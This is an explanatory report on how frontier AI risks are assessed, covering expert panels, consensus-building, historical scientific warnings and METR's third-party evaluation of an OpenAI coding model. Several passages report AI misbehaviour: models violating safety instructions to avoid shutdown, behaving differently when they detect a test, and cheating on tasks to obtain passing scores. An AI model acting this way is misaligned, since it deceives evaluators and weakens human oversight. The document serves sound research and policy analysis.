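# How scientists assess frontier AI risks: testing, expert panels and the search for consensus

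## What scientists are asked to contribute, and why evidence on AI risk is hard to get

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose AI can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing, coding and analysis. Since 2023, governments have asked scientists how dangerous frontier models are. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments declared that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI" and asked for a scientific report on the evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition of that report, the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026. The United Nations General Assembly created its own scientific panel in 2025, and the members set out their first findings in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

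Many of the scientists who assess AI risks work at universities. Others work for companies that build the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or for government bodies that test them, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Non-profit groups also measure what models can do. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI agents (systems that use tools to plan and act towards a goal with little human supervision) can finish, while Epoch AI runs tests and collects data on the industry. National academies comment on drafts, and conferences decide which research gets published and noticed. The *International AI Safety Report* lists contributors from nearly all of these groups, including writers from Stanford, Oxford and Epoch AI, a secretariat with staff from the UK institute, and reviewers from the Royal Society, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. The companies therefore comment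 on an assessment of their own products, although the writers keep full discretion over the text.

### The dangers in question

Frontier risks are dangers that come from the abilities of the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues call them "emerging risks" and note that some have already caused documented harm, while others are uncertain but could be severe.

The risk of biological misuse is that AI could help someone with little training make a dangerous pathogen or toxin. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. This result does not establish that the models would provide that help.

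Cyber misuse is the use of AI to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Scientists have real events to study in this area, since security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations.

Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Much of the evidence for it comes from laboratories. The United Nations panel reports that AI systems there have violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. It is harder to determine how far such behaviour carries over to systems in ordinary use.

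### Producing evidence, summarising it, agreeing on it

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) separates three tasks scientists can perform for policymakers. They can generate evidence, for instance by testing models. They can synthesise evidence by collecting existing studies and weighing what they show together. They can also form a scientific consensus.

Bommasani defines rigorous evidence as information from methods that are "transparent, replicable, and methodologically sound". These methods may be theory, simulations, deployments or evaluations (structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves). Scientific consensus is general agreement among the experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time.

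These standards are hard to meet for AI. A company that tests an unreleased model and publishes a summary may have done careful work, but nobody outside the company can repeat the test. The "over time" condition is also difficult because the models being studied go out of date in months.

The tasks are also at very different stages of development. Evidence comes from academic papers, company reports and journalism, and NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. Yet basic gaps remain. For example, Bommasani says there is still very little evidence on what people use the models for.

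Synthesis is rarer, partly because AI researchers give surveys of existing work less prestige than new findings. Its rules are also looser than in older fields. Public health experts use a scoring system called GRADE to decide whether studies are fit to inform policy. The first *International AI Safety Report* did not require its sources to be peer reviewed, and chose them by judging their originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations. That is defensible in such a fast-moving field, but it makes the result depend heavily on who writes it.

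Bommasani found no established process for reaching consensus and argued that NeurIPS should create one. He wrote before the UN panel was created, so the gap is now smaller. He doesn't think disagreement among AI researchers rules out such a process, because they need not agree on everything. A good process would leave room for debate and record uncertainty and dissent along with any agreement. He also warns that rival bodies that each try to speak for the experts may split the field they want to unite, even though teams that run the same experiment usually help each other.

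### Why the hazards resist measurement

The worst outcomes feared from AI have not happened, so scientists cannot calculate how often they occur, as an aviation regulator can with crashes per million flights. To assess the risk that AI will help cause a pandemic, for example, they measure something related, such as a model's answers to virology questions, and reason from there to the danger, though each step of that reasoning can go wrong.

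Evidence is also hard to get because AI systems change quickly. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, or grew roughly threefold to eightfold a year. Planning for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* began in February 2025, a year before publication, so at those rates the systems at the end of the process could handle tasks several times longer than the systems at the start. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers increasingly improve a model's performance after its initial training, by refining it and by letting it use more computing power while it works out an answer. A test result therefore applies to one model in one configuration, and someone with a larger computing budget may get better performance from the same model.

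Harm also depends on the user and the obstacles the user faces. Instructions for a dangerous procedure are of little use to someone who cannot handle the equipment. A filter that blocks those instructions does nothing once somebody has downloaded the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour) and retrained it to comply. According to the UN panel, models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, so a safety score based on English prompts can overstate how safe a model is. Even well-documented effects vary with the setting. The panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, but also Danish data showing almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

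Some of the newest models can distinguish a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Their good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use.

Policymakers therefore face what both international groups call the evidence dilemma. They need evidence before they act, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act well. Bengio and colleagues stress that acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. There is no agreement on how much evidence a government should demand. The UN panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and suggests, among other things, testing models on real tasks and tracking systems more closely after release. Such tests cost more to build than question-and-answer tests, and few organisations have paid for them.

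### How one figure aged

The mathematics test FrontierMath shows how quickly evidence becomes outdated. It consists of several hundred very hard problems, nearly all unpublished so that models cannot memorise the solutions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones that suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The test measures ability, and a high score is not dangerous in itself, but expert panels use such scores to show governments how fast AI is advancing.

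In July 2026 the UN panel reported a best score of 88% on FrontierMath Tiers 1-3, up from 19% in January 2025. By September the best score had reached 94%, according to Todd's (2026) review of 18 months of forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The share of problems that the best model failed had therefore halved, from 12% to 6%, within about two months of the panel's publication.

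That comparison holds only if both numbers cover the same tiers, which they very probably do, although Todd does not name them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives that model 98% on Tier 4, so a record of 94% in September is too low for Tier 4 but fits the lower tiers. The panel's own number is one point higher than expected. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. The panel either used a later run or took the figure from the wrong tier, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.

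The change to the test itself does make a difference. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version, after an audit had addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records 123 corrected problems and five deletions in Tiers 1 to 3, which left 295 problems. All scores rose. If every error had made a right answer count as wrong, a perfect solver would have scored only about 57% on the old version. The best result that OpenAI listed for Tiers 1 to 3 when it launched GPT-5.5 in April was 52.4%, not far below that maximum.

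So the 19% score almost certainly comes from the faulty test and the 88% score from the corrected one, which means the correction accounts for some of the rise. The same is true of Todd's increase from 40% at the end of 2025. The rise from 88% to 94% doesn't have this problem, because both scores almost certainly come from the corrected test. AI progress in mathematics was very fast either way, but a minister who took the panel's curve as a clean measure of its speed would have been misled, even though the test's makers are unusually open about their mistakes.

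FrontierMath is one of several benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) with faults. Epoch AI began auditing others in October 2026. That month, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that four new reviews had found one benchmark sound and three flawed, and that four more benchmarks had too little information to judge. With top scores now so close to the maximum, the group has also started on harder material. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a newer test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026.

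### Who holds the evidence

Companies know most about frontier models because they make them. The UN panel reports that 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector. Companies also design most of the methods for testing the models' safety, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is standard. Some leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed a risk threshold. That may well be prudent, but the developers set the thresholds themselves and no outside body verifies them.

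A university team can put questions to any model on the market and publish the answers, so a 91% share of the models does not amount to a 91% share of the evidence. Other research requires access to a model's internal activity. One promising method trains a small program, called a classifier, to judge from that activity whether the model is being honest. For closed models, the developers would have to grant this access. Researchers need no permission to study open-weight models, which anyone can download, but these models lag behind. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the best of them level with the top closed models of six to seven months earlier, so independent scientists who need full access study the danger about half a year late.

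Unequal access to computing power widens the gap between AI companies and outside scientists. Only a handful of organisations can afford to train the most powerful systems. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15% and all other countries had 10%. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record-holders it names all belong to companies, including Microsoft and Meta. At that pace, the record more than triples every year relative to a university cluster that stays the same size. Governments are also short of computing power, and the UN panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

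Industry money also reaches the institutions that are supposed to provide an outside view. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath test and has exclusive access to part of it, as Epoch AI discloses. An Anthropic model led the June 2026 ranking, which gives no sign that the funding improved OpenAI's position, but OpenAI still paid for a test that ranks its own models. Bommasani describes broader ties at NeurIPS, pointing to the many industry people who attend, the make-up of its leadership and its extensive dependence on the AI industry for funding, though he puts no figure on the money. He believes the conference can manage the problem much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because the conference can replace a reviewer who has a stake in a paper but has no such substitute for the companies that fund it.

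## Scientists warning about their own field, from Asilomar in 1975 to the AI statements

Molecular biologists had their own conflict of interest in the 1970s, because those who best understood the hazards of recombinant DNA also wanted to use it. This new technique joins pieces of DNA from different organisms. Researchers could splice a frog gene into a small ring of bacterial DNA and put the ring into *Escherichia coli*, which copied the gene whenever it divided. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, so some scientists worried that a bacterium carrying toxin or tumour virus genes might escape and infect people.

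### The recombinant DNA pause

In April 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg met colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to discuss a request for advice from the president of the National Academy of Sciences. That July, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, David Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique, so the request applied to their own work.

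The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause in recombinant DNA research as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and reports that many scientists protested but everyone complied. *Time* magazine described an earlier attempt in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. That attempt failed after Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris published anyway.

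Berg's group had also asked for an international conference, which met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Time reported that 134 scientists attended, while the National Library of Medicine put the number at 150, along with some lawyers. The participants voted on a draft, which the organisers then revised. On 20 May, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences approved the final version, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975).

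The participants agreed almost unanimously that research could resume if every experiment had adequate containment, and that containment should rise with the estimated risk. For the safest experiments, ordinary good laboratory practice was enough. The riskiest permitted experiments needed a sealed laboratory with airlocks and low air pressure, so that air would flow inward. Scientists could add a biological barrier by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, had to wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that followed the same pattern, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment.

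The pause held partly because few laboratories could do the experiments. Most of them depended on public money, and once the guidelines existed, the NIH could withdraw a grant from a laboratory that broke them. The request was also modest, since it covered only certain experiments and lasted about seven months. The guidelines did not bind companies that paid for their own research, but the biotechnology industry hardly existed in 1974. That gap matters much more for frontier AI, where companies pay for most of the work and no public funder has similar power over them.

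Historians and policy scholars have admired Asilomar less than many scientists have. Sheldon Krimsky, in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), and Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), criticised a small group of biologists for defining the problem as laboratory safety, which biologists could solve themselves. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda. The public had no say in the decisions, and people outside the field soon demanded one. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents to review them. The panel let the work go ahead with extra precautions, which is good evidence that laypeople could have handled the subject.

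The feared accidents never happened, and the NIH began to relax its rules before the decade ended. Berg became less sure about the pause. In a 1977 interview, recounted in the history magazine Distillations, he said, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," but added that he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it again. His doubt is understandable, but a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger later turns out to be small, and nobody in 1974 had the data to rule it out.

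### A warning against mirror life

Half a century later, biologists opposed research to create mirror bacteria before anyone could make one. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024 Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, concluded that a mirror bacterium could cause lethal infections across many species. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss it or respond weakly. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It could still feed, because some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and might then spread through the environment like an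 invasive species with few predators.

The biologists at Asilomar had relied on containment, but Adamala and colleagues rejected it for mirror bacteria, because even if scientists made a bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, someone else could engineer that dependence away. The foreseeable benefits were also small, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. The group therefore recommended that mirror organisms "should not be created" without compelling evidence that they would not pose extraordinary dangers. It asked funders not to support the work and called for steps to prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. It proposed no new limits on ordinary research into mirror molecules.

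Some of the signatories had spent years working towards mirror life, and most of the group had begun as sceptics. Their change of mind carries weight because they lost something by it. However, Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that the biosecurity group of Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, had suggested looking into the risk.

The response was quick. Two signatories wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that several American funders have ruled out paying for the work and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Major scientific bodies had not imposed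 a moratorium by February 2026. Stopping required fairly little sacrifice, since few people worked on the problem and nobody had a product to lose. The US National Science Foundation's two awards for mirror cells in 2019 totaled nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*.

Deciding which research to allow is harder. A mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that would assemble mirror proteins, might simplify drug manufacturing, but it would also remove a major obstacle to making a mirror cell. According to Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. But Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, still describes mirror life as hypothetical, and RAND, the research organisation that published the guide in November,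 estimates that it is ten to 30 years away.

The biologist Andrew Ellington doubted both the risk and the value of raising the alarm so early, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. In Ireland's account, computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but it is less certain that the bacteria would evade immune defences. Biosecurity researchers have listed experiments that could help settle such questions without bringing anyone closer to creating a mirror organism, but AI researchers have no equally safe way to test their worst fears.

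### Three public statements on AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed.

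Those who refused to sign the letter gave different reasons. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said he disagreed with its premise. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who had written an influential critique of large language models, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected present harms, such as the exploitation of workers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said his company was not training GPT-5 at the time. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk started his own AI company the same year.

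Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit group, published a one-sentence statement that called preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", to rank with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. This time Altman signed, as did the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with Bengio, Zeng and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. LeCun again disagreed, arguing that superhuman AI did not yet exist and that it was premature to discuss how to make it safe. The statement committed nobody to any action, which helps to explain why company heads could sign it and keep building AI. But it made the subject respectable in politics. The British government announced the Bletchley summit the following month, although it is impossible to say how much the statement contributed.

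On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand than before. Signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to the institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the ban should end only after scientists reach a broad consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", and only with "strong public buy-in". A signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

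More than 1,000 experts and public figures, including Hinton and Bengio, had signed the superintelligence statement when The Decoder published *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The total later passed 50,000, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Most of the signatories, Prince Harry among them, were not AI researchers, so the total is weak evidence of opinion in the field. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one. Its demand would have restricted their own plans, though that may not be why they didn't sign.

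No government had adopted the prohibition by late 2026, though politicians were listening. Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public meeting on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). The speakers included Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University.

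### When could the prohibition end?

The condition about public support is the easier one to check because polls can measure it. When plex (2025) posted the text on a forum as *Statement on Superintelligence*, a commenter cited a poll in which 5% of respondents supported fast, unregulated development. Someone would still have to decide what level of support counts as "strong", and in which countries.

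Scientific consensus is harder to reach because nobody can gather the rigorous evidence that Bommasani's definition requires about a system that does not exist and that the ban would forbid. The signatories also asked for agreement that superintelligence "will be done" safely, which is partly a prediction about how companies and governments will behave. A researcher could believe that a safe design exists and still doubt that a company in a race would use it.

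A workable test of consensus would require a developer to present evidence for a specific safety claim, such as that operators can always shut a system down. An independent panel could then examine the evidence and publish any dissent. Results from weaker systems would count only if the panel had good reason to think they applied to stronger ones. A survey of AI researchers would not be enough, because it could record optimism unsupported by evidence. This procedure would still leave room for argument, but developers would know what they had to show. Without it, supporters of the ban can always say that consensus is missing, and opponents can declare it whenever enough sympathetic experts agree.

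### What invited scientists have agreed on

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring a limited group of senior Chinese and Western scientists together to negotiate the wording of agreements, unlike open letters, which anyone who likes the text can sign. Bengio, Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, started the dialogues in October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares them with the East–West meetings of scientists that followed a 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell on nuclear weapons.

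The participants have met five times. At Oxford in 2023, they called for global action. In Beijing in 2024, they recommended "red lines" that AI development should not cross, such as building systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Later that year, in Venice, they described AI safety as a global public good. In Shanghai in July 2025, they addressed the risk that advanced systems would pursue goals their makers did not intend.

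Their fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, produced a more urgent and specific text, which Tsinghua University published in full. The scientists predicted that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They considered some damage likely because preparation had lagged. They asked governments and developers to set thresholds at which a model must be tested before release, and to write these into a legal agreement rather than rely on voluntary promises. They also wanted mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, and they wanted leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models so that developers would not be the only ones evaluating them.

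Governments have moved more slowly than scientists. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start official talks on AI, two years after the previous round. In the Chinese version of the essay, published by Tsinghua University, Xiao says that experts have already discussed many of the technical questions, in IDAIS and elsewhere, and that the main obstacle is now political. This is probably right for cybercrime and biological weapons, where both governments fear the same attackers. It is less convincing for loss of control, where the technical problems remain unsolved.

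The Singapore Consensus has the narrower purpose of agreeing on what safety researchers should study. More than 100 participants met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 for the first edition, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). They divided the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. After another meeting in May 2026, Casper and Mindermann led the writing of the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with Oskar Galeev. The contributors came from 13 countries and included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

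The new edition adds societal resilience as a fourth area because growing misuse has shown that prevention alone is not enough. It also gives more attention to open-weight models and evaluation awareness. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

Casper and Mindermann argue that rivals can cooperate on some safety research without losing much, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. This helps explain how competitors could agree. The choice of subject also helped, because the writers left out policy research, and a company can support more research on shutdown methods without promising to shut down any system. The writers also made agreement easier by circulating a draft, revising it over several rounds of comments and keeping the points that seemed to have broad support.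 They report no vote, and the contributors took part as individuals, so a name on the list does not commit an employer or show agreement with every sentence.

These agreements are also not independent of one another. All four founders of IDAIS sit on the Singapore steering committee, as does Tegmark, whose institute organised the open letters of 2023 and 2025. Anyone who counts each document as a separate expert judgement will overestimate how many experts have reached the same view.

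### Self-restraint at NeurIPS

AI researchers have also tried to make reflection on social impact part of ordinary publishing. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, covering harms as well as benefits. In 2021 it replaced the separate statement with a checklist on which authors report, among other things, whether they have discussed possible negative effects. Answering no is not grounds for rejection on its own.

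Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, in *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), collected the impact statements from all the papers at the 2020 conference and analysed how willing authors were to discuss harms. They concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. Their data cannot show whether anyone changed or abandoned a project because of the requirement. There is reason to doubt that many did, since authors wrote the statements after finishing the research, when stopping would have meant discarding a completed paper. The NIH guidelines, by contrast, applied before an experiment began and were tied to grant money.

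### Is a warning evidence?

The case for speaking out is that experts can see dangers that others cannot. If a scientist has good reason to expect serious harm and can warn people without great sacrifice, staying silent leaves them exposed to a danger they had no chance to judge. The duty to warn is stronger for scientists whose own work adds to the danger, as it was for Boyer and Cohen.

Scientists can have a duty to warn about a risk and still be wrong about it. Signatures on a letter record opinions, and the organisers choose both the wording and the people they approach first. There is usually no record of those who disagree. Warnings can also benefit the people who give them. In comments on mirror life published by Science Media Centre Spain, one scientist described a "firefighter-pyromaniac paradox", in which researchers start a fire, raise the alarm and then offer to put it out. AI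 companies are open to the same suspicion, since describing their technology as enormously dangerous also advertises it as enormously powerful.

Expert opinion still has some value as evidence. It counts for more when experts speak against their own interests, and for much more when they give reasons that others can check. The mirror-life group did both, publishing a technical report of about 300 pages and inviting critics to find errors in it. The extinction statement of 2023 gave no argument, so readers could learn that Hinton and Altman were worried but not whether they were right to be. The statement justified further investigation, which governments then asked scientists to do, but it did not show how large the risk was.

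The London declaration's forecast is easier to check because it has a date. Its signatories expect that by April 2027 people with few resources will be able to carry out some attacks that once required a state. Checking this will require agreement on which attacks count, and the signatories did not list them.

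## Testing of frontier models by outside evaluators

A third-party evaluation is a test of an AI model by people who do not work for its developer. The scientists who signed the London declaration wanted more of these tests because a company that tests its own product has a financial interest in the result. Outside testers already examine many frontier models before release, mostly under voluntary agreements. The developer therefore decides which version they see, how long they have to test it and how much they learn about it.

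### A two-week test in November 2025

One of the best-documented tests is an evaluation of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by the non-profit group METR. *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025) reports the results and includes a dated log of METR's access. METR examined two risks from this model and any that OpenAI might build in the next six months. Such a model might make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or it might acquire the computers and money it needed to run without human help and keep them when people tried to shut it down.

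On 4 November OpenAI gave METR an early checkpoint, a snapshot of a model in development. The next day METR gained access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and sent OpenAI a list of questions about how it had trained the model. OpenAI provided a second checkpoint on 7 November, answered the most important questions on 10 November, and confirmed the next day that the second checkpoint was the final one. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. Except for some results from the early checkpoint, all the results METR published date from after that warning. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, so it had only about two days of the two-week evaluation to test the right version before that report was due.

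METR's main measure was the model's time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model attempted 170 software tasks, and METR fitted a curve relating its success rate to the time humans needed. The curve crossed 50% at 2 hours and 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 75 minutes to almost six hours. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about 30 minutes.

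Some of these numbers depended on judgement. The model sometimes cheated by getting a passing score without solving the task as intended. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's staff confirmed cheating in 14 of them and scored those as failures. Counting those 14 runs as successes would have made the horizon about an hour longer. The staff also found seven faulty tasks. Dropping these tasks and counting the cheating runs as successes would have raised the horizon to 5 hours and 15 minutes, roughly double the published figure.

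METR then projected the trend in OpenAI's models forward, allowing for the possibility that the company was already using a better model internally. Its deliberately pessimistic estimate was a horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger and concluded that the risk was low.

That conclusion also depends on statements from OpenAI that METR assumed were true but did not verify. OpenAI said that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities, that training had not directly pushed the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning, and that the company knew of no evidence against METR's core results. If the first assurance were false, the measured horizon would be a poor measure of what the model could do.

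METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. The two sides informally agreed that staff would check only for confidential information, and METR reports that the review changed no conclusions. However, OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR published the report on 19 November, the day OpenAI released the model. The test was a pilot that gave METR no formal oversight role, so OpenAI was free to act on the result or ignore it. The result was reassuring, so the case can't show how OpenAI would have responded to an alarming one.

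### Three kinds of tester

METR is one of several non-profit and commercial evaluators that work by agreement with developers. Others include Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio, which tests what models know about dangerous biology. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, published by METR, it takes no payment for its assessments but accepts access and free use of models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. METR produced 12 of its 15 listed model evaluation reports in partnership with a developer. The other three concern models whose weights anyone can download, made by the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

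Cooperation can also give outside evaluators access they could not get on their own. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, along with private information about how staff used and monitored them. This access matters because a dangerous model can do harm inside a company before outsiders hear of it, and a test just before release comes too late to catch that harm.

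Government institutes form a second group. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce. They can bring in intelligence agencies and brief ministers directly, which a charity cannot do. But they too have depended mainly on developers' goodwill for access to pre-release models.

Ten governments and blocs, including the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In joint exercises, the institutes run the same tests and compare the results. One exercise used prompts in ten languages, and another, in 2025, studied how AI agents handle sensitive data, fraud and cybersecurity tasks. The main aim is to improve testing methods. If two competent institutes get different scores from the same model,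 at least one published score is misleading, and it is better to discover this on a model that is already public. The exercises do not replace each institute's own pre-release tests.

Academics usually have only the access any customer can buy. They can pick their own questions and publish without asking anyone, which is an advantage over METR. But they start after release, when any harm may already have begun, and they test a product whose filters can hide what the underlying model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists further obstacles for outside testers. Companies update a model halfway through a study, which invalidates the earlier results. Some substitute a weaker version without telling anyone when their servers are overloaded. Companies also limit the number of questions per minute so tightly that a large study may be impractical.

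Testers with early access have a different problem, a shortage of time. The blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect published testing periods for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and spot-checked the results. METR had three weeks for GPT-5 but only seven days for GPT-4.5. SecureBio had eight days for GPT-5.5. The UK institute had eight days for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, also asked to look at Opus 4.6, declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. The list leaves out tests whose length wasn't disclosed, so these periods may not be typical. Most of them are well short of the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers describes as appropriate for most such evaluations.

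### What each level of access can reveal

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box.

With black-box access, a tester sends queries and reads the replies. A dangerous reply proves the model can produce it, but a harmless one is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or have refused, or the tester may need to ask a better question. Developers can help narrow down the explanation by providing a "helpful-only" version that they have not trained to refuse, or by letting the tester read the chain of thought. Even then, testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions.

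Grey-box access gives testers a few more tools. The most useful is fine-tuning, in which the tester trains the model further on chosen examples. This can bring out abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal. If a model still fails at a task after competent fine-tuning, the tester has much better grounds for concluding that it cannot do the task. Testers may also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word and let testers estimate how probable a reply is without waiting for the model to produce it.

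White-box access lets testers see a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Testers can search them for signs of dishonesty, or alter them to see whether hidden behaviour emerges. In experiments on open-weight models, these methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that questioning alone did not reveal. Charnock and colleagues found no case up to January 2026 in which an outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model. White-box access would make claims about a model's honesty more credible, though testers could still misinterpret the activations.

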